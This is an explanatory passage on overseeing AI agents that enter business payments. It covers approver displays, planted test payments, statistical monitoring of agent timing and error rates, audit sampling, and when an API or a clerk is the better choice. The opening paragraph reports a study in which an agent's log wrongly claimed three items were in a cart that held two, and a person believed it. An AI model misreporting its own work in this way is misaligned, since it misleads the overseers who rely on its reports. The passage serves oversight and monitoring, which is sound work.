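People miss errors even when they are trying to find them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology firm work with a computer-use agent. In 10 of 12 attempts to compare the prices of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets, the person and the agent together got the wrong answer. In another task, the agent recorded in its log that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, though the cart held only two.

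In their last study, also with 12 people, the researchers tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. An approver of payments should therefore see results before any account of how the agent reached them:

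- The supplier, amount, invoice number and bank account as the ledger stores them, next to the same values from the approved invoice.
- Every difference between the two, and every postcondition that is still unresolved.
- Recent payments to the same supplier, which would reveal a duplicate.
- Any change to the bank account since the last payment, with the login that made it.

A prompt such as "Allow a click at (640, 410)?" contains none of this.

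Supervision helps in some cases. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent, but supervising took more mental effort and narrowed their attention.

According to *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people may not realise when their oversight is slipping. Asking approvers whether they are paying attention is therefore not much use. A company can measure their attention by planting wrong payments among the real ones and blocking the planted ones from the bank file. A clerk who approves ten of 50 planted payments is missing about a fifth of such errors. Sending the clerk fewer payments may help. Somebody who sees 200 payments a day with one error will get used to approving, whereas an error is much harder to overlook in a list of 20 doubtful payments with four errors.

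### Monitoring in service

An agent that passed its acceptance test can get worse after an update to the model, the accounts package or the remote desktop. Variation in the time it takes per case may give an early warning. In *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control*, Průcha (2023) collected the time per case for 12 RPA processes, ten in banking and two in human resources, and compared the variation in those times with each process's success rate. His best measure of variation was the average distance from the mean, divided by the mean. If three cases take 10, 20 and 30 seconds, the mean is 20, the average distance is 6.7, and the measure is 0.33.

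Variation in timing had a correlation of −0.91 with the success rate, so processes with erratic timing tended to fail more. Without the two processes that failed most often, the correlation in the published figures is still about −0.81. The number of unusually slow or fast cases did not predict success, perhaps because one slow case may only mean the server was busy.

There are exceptions, such as the one process with a 100% success rate, which had more variable timing (0.24) than a process that succeeded in 82% of cases (0.21). The study compared different processes and did not test whether a change in a robot's timing is a sign that it has started to fail. Průcha does not explain how the companies determined success. If they counted every case that finished without an error message as a success, they counted silent failures as successes too. AI agents vary more than scripts even when they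 work well, so a company should compare an agent with its own record from the acceptance test.

The same approach works for other signals, such as steps per payment, repeated clicks and the share of unresolved results. If 2% of payments were unresolved in the test, a day with 1,000 payments should have about 20. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, so more than 33 unresolved payments would be over three standard deviations above the expected number and a good reason to pause the agent. A sudden drop to zero is also worth investigating, because the check itself may have stopped working.

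None of these signals reveals a wrong payment that looks normal. To find one, somebody has to compare a random sample of payments, including those that passed every check, with the invoices and the bank's report. If a clerk audits 60 a month and finds no errors for a year, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 240 on the error rate. Random audits are slow to detect a new fault. If a fault makes 1% of payments wrong, a month's sample of 60 has only a 45% chance of including any. Random audits therefore work best alongside daily reconciliation, which covers every payment, and a fixed set of test entries that the company repeats after each update.

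All this takes staff time, so a company should plan only the monitoring it will actually carry out. GSA, for example, planned weekly log reviews but never did them.

### When an API or a person is the better choice

Building an API costs more at the start than using an agent, but less per entry. If it costs $60,000 and saves $3 on each entry, including the cost of checking, it pays for itself after 20,000 entries. A company with 1,000 payments a month would recover the cost in 20 months, which is reasonable if it plans to keep the accounts package for five years but not if it will replace the package next year. An API is also the better choice if a duplicate would be very costly and the system can recognise an idempotency key, because entry through a screen has no equivalent safeguard. Some old packages can also import a file of payments, and a scripted robot may be cheaper and more accurate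 than an agent if the layout rarely changes.

Other tasks should stay with staff. If a mistake would be serious and the only evidence of an effect is the screen on which the agent acted, nobody can verify the work well enough. Rare tasks are also poorly suited to agents. A company that makes 40 foreign tax payments a year will never have enough cases to show that an agent's failure rate is low, and a clerk can make the payments in a few days.

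Checking and correcting an agent's work sometimes takes more time than the agent saves. Suppose a clerk needs three minutes to enter a payment, one minute to review each of the agent's entries, and 15 minutes to sort out each problem. If 5% of the entries have problems, the agent's work takes an average of 1.75 minutes of staff time per payment. At 15%, it takes 3.25 minutes, and the clerk would be quicker alone. In that case, the company can still have the agent find the invoice and prepare a draft, and have the clerk check the fields and post it.
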